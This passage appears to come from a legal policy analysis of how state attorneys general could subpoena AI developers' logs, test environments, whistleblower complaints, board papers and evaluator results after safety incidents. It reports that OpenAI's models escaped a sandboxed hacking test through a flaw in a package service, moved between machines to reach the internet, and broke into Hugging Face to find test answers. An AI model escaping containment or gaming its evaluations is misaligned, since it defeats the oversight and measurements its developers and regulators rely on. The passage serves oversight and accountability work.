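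Raw transcripts and logs show what a model did at each step. They are relevant if the state suspects that a report left something out, but there may be too many to read. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack on its systems, and California's complaint describes hundreds of agents working together. A request for the logs of every test would produce far more.

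A developer that objects to this burden needs evidence of it. Airbnb lost the same argument because no employee had sworn to what compliance would involve. An engineer would have to explain how much data exists, which systems hold it and how long it would take to collect. A judge might still be skeptical if the company sells software that reads large amounts of text quickly. A reasonable compromise would be all the logs from the days around a known incident, every alert from the monitoring system, and a random sample of other test runs. If the sample showed problems, the state could ask for more.

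A state that wants logs should also ask for them in their original format. The Alabama Attorney General asked for most of OpenAI's electronic documents as single-page images, with no more than 1,000 in a folder, but made exceptions for spreadsheets and databases. Images work for letters and memos, but a log with millions of lines would be very hard to search in that form.

Records about the test environment, the computers and software in which a test runs, are essential if the state is investigating an escape. OpenAI had cut its models off from the internet except through one internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. To judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen this, an investigator would need network diagrams, security reviews from before the test, and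 a list of the safeguards OpenAI had switched off.

If the state is investigating flattery, the prompts (the questions and instructions that testers gave the model) matter much more than the network. The company's best objection is that test questions lose their value if they leak, because a model that has seen the answers will score well without having the ability being measured. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI has said that its models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. A judge could let the state's experts read all the prompts on the company's premises and take away a sample. Diagrams that reveal weaknesses in the company's current network deserve similar protection.

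### Incident reviews, staff complaints and board papers

A company's best objection to handing over an incident review is that it prepared the review for litigation, though this protects lawyers' assessments better than engineers' findings. Incident reporting laws could weaken that objection, because a company must gather some of the same facts for its regulators whether or not it expects a lawsuit. New York's new AI office may consider requiring information after a critical safety incident, which could weaken the objection further. The company and the state could agree on a factual timeline, with the original logs attached and an engineer available to answer questions.

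Staff complaints made before an incident can show what the company knew at the time. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain safety employees report dangers anonymously, and to give anyone who does a monthly update on the company's response. Developers must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

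A demand for complaints about a particular test would be hard to challenge, but Alabama demanded every complaint about the safety or security of any model test, which is much easier to challenge. The best objection is that employees may stop reporting problems if their names go to a government office. Under a compromise modeled on New York's settlement with Airbnb, the company would replace each name with a code, and the state could later ask who wrote a complaint that mattered.

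An investigator should ask for more than the complaints made through the official process, which covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains the test computers might not qualify, and may instead have sent a warning in an ordinary chat message.

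Board papers can show whether senior people heard about a problem and what they decided to do. The state has a strong claim to the parts about safety testing, particularly if it suspects that the company told investors or the public something different. The company can fairly object that most board papers concern strategy, finances or legal advice. The likely compromise is that the company hands over the agendas, the minutes and papers on safety, and a list of anything withheld as privileged. California might also get financial papers, because courts consider a defendant's wealth when they set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general could also use the office's power over charities to seek OpenAI's board records.

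### Unreleased models and their weights

An attorney general has a stronger basis for investigating an unreleased model under SB 53 than under ordinary consumer protection law. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a sufficiently large model, and its framework must cover risks from internal use. Only the transparency report can wait until release. A developer may argue that ordinary consumer protection law doesn't cover a model nobody can buy, so the state would need another connection, such as a public assurance about how the company tests its experimental models.

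The better objection is that details of an unreleased model would be extremely valuable to competitors. A judge could therefore limit the demand to safety testing, excluding training methods, source code and product plans. Alabama asked for all materials on OpenAI's unreleased model without making this distinction.

A demand for the model's weights would be the weakest. California's definition of a "writing" covers symbols recorded on any tangible thing, so the state could argue that it includes weights, which are billions of numbers stored on a disk. But a judge would probably refuse to order a copy, because it could be stolen, if the company offered to demonstrate the model instead. Live access, which would let investigators type their own prompts, is more useful and less dangerous, but it would amount to a new test.

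### Results held by METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators

Developers often ask outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. An attorney general can subpoena an evaluator that has relevant records even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing, just as New York subpoenaed Exxon's auditor. AI evaluators have no recognized privilege of their own, though a developer might claim protection for work an evaluator did for the developer's lawyers.

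The records would be relevant because a developer's transparency report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Evaluators' emails could show whether they had enough time, whether the company refused them access, and whether their published report omitted a finding. A confidentiality agreement would not normally defeat a valid subpoena, although it might require the evaluator to warn the developer, which could then object. Some evaluators might welcome a court order because it would let them disclose what they had promised to keep secret.

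The best objection is practical, because evaluators have small staffs and depend on developers to let them in. If their notes regularly ended up with law enforcement, developers might invite them less often or show them less. This isn't a reason to refuse under either state's test for enforcing subpoenas, but a judge could consider it when deciding how much an evaluator must produce.

The state should therefore start with the developer. Alabama's instructions cover every relevant document OpenAI controls, whoever prepared it, so they would include evaluators' reports. Starting with the developer also avoids a dispute over jurisdiction if the evaluator is based in another state or abroad. The state could then ask the evaluator only for what the developer lacks, such as the testers' own notes and early drafts.

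### Alabama's request for hacking tests, redrafted

In Request 16 of its subpoena, Alabama asks for "all materials relating in any way" to current or past tests that prompt OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking, including any use of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The request has no start date and does not specify which models or whose files it covers, or how the tests relate to a possible violation. Alabama defined "document" at length but not "materials".

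A judge in California or New York might enforce part of this request, because both states apply lenient tests. But OpenAI would have good grounds to withhold records while it negotiated, and a New York judge could quash the request entirely, as one did in the Airbnb case.

Alabama's purpose is narrower than its request. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, wanted to know "what happened and why it happened" and how OpenAI planned to fix it, Knowles reported. If California had wanted the same information, it could have written this:

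1. The Attorney General is investigating whether OpenAI misled the public about how it contained and monitored hacking tests, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law and section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code.
2. This request covers GPT-5.6 Sol and the pre-release model in OpenAI's July 2026 post about Hugging Face, from January 1 to July 31, 2026.
3. Search the files of the ten employees most responsible for designing, approving, running and monitoring the tests, and of the two most senior executives who received reports on them.
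4. For each test that prompted these models to attempt advanced hacking, produce:
   - the test plan, approvals, final report and last draft of that report
   - documents sufficient to show how the test environment connected to the internet and which safeguards OpenAI had removed
   - every alert that an agent had left or tried to leave the environment, with the logs from 24 hours before and after it
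   - messages about whether the environment was secure or whether to stop a test
5. OpenAI may replace working attack code and details of unrepaired software flaws with a short description, if it lets the state's experts inspect the originals at its offices. It need not produce model weights or training methods.

The first paragraph cites the part of SB 53 that prohibits misleading statements. The seven-month period starts on the day SB 53 took effect and includes the weeks before the attack, when, California alleges, OpenAI's agents had already escaped. The state may not know the employees' names, so the request identifies them by their responsibilities. With these limits, OpenAI would have to search only 12 people's files instead of the whole company's. The request should easily meet California's three requirements of authority, definiteness and relevance.

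The fifth paragraph covers the most dangerous details without letting OpenAI alone decide what the state may see. Investigators rarely need a working attack program to tell whether a company was monitoring its tests, but they may need an expert to confirm that a redacted passage contains such a program.

For New York, the first paragraph would have to cite sections 63(12) and 349 instead, because the RAISE Act did not apply to tests in 2026. It should also identify statements that OpenAI made to consumers, since section 349 covers only consumer-oriented conduct. If OpenAI challenged the request, the attorney general would need a sworn statement of the facts behind it. The statement could cite OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the attack and give the date and wording of each public assurance that seemed to conflict with them. Myerson, the New York City official who subpoenaed a moving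 company, lost because she gave too few such details.

However, the redraft would not cover a warning that an engineer wrote in 2025, or a similar escape by another model. The state could add a short request for earlier warnings about the same test environment, or wait and use the first set of records to justify a second subpoena.

### Existing records and new tests

A state probably cannot use an investigative subpoena to make a company run a test. California's section 11181 covers records, written questions, testimony and tangible things, but does not mention experiments. The state's rules for discovery in lawsuits do let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information. A company could therefore argue that the legislature allowed testing only after someone has sued. In New York, a subpoena can call for books, papers and other things, and courts generally do not make parties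 create new documents for discovery.

The state's best counterargument is *Morton Salt*, in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt companies to file reports they had not yet written. But a federal statute expressly allowed the FTC to require such reports, and the companies already had the information. A developer that has never measured whether its model can copy itself to another computer has no answer to report.

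A state can require a company to do some new work. California can send written questions, and Facebook had to compile lists of apps if Massachusetts was entitled to the information. By the same reasoning, a state could ask OpenAI to search its logs and count how often agents had left a test environment, even if nobody had counted before. Rerunning an old test on a model is different because the result does not exist yet. A company's witness must report what the company can reasonably find out, but a judge is unlikely to extend that duty to running a new experiment.

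An attorney general can also test any model that the public can use, as New York's investigator searched Airbnb's website before the state sent its subpoena. This is an inexpensive way to check whether a chatbot flatters users or gives dangerous advice. It would be less useful for an unreleased model, or for an older version that the company has since changed. The company might agree to demonstrate such a model under supervision, especially if the alternative was a legal dispute over access to its weights.

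A state that sues has more options. California can now ask to test OpenAI's systems through discovery, although OpenAI could object to the risk and expense. If the state wins or settles, the judgment could require regular tests.

Alabama also told OpenAI to hand over relevant records it obtains after its first response, so the subpoena could cover results from new hacking tests even though Alabama did not order the tests. This could discourage a company from running tests that might embarrass it. SB 53 reduces that risk by requiring a large developer to carry out whatever testing its framework promises, but a company could respond by promising less testing.

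California may soon require more testing. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). If developers undergo these assessments, the attorney general could subpoena the results without ordering any tests.
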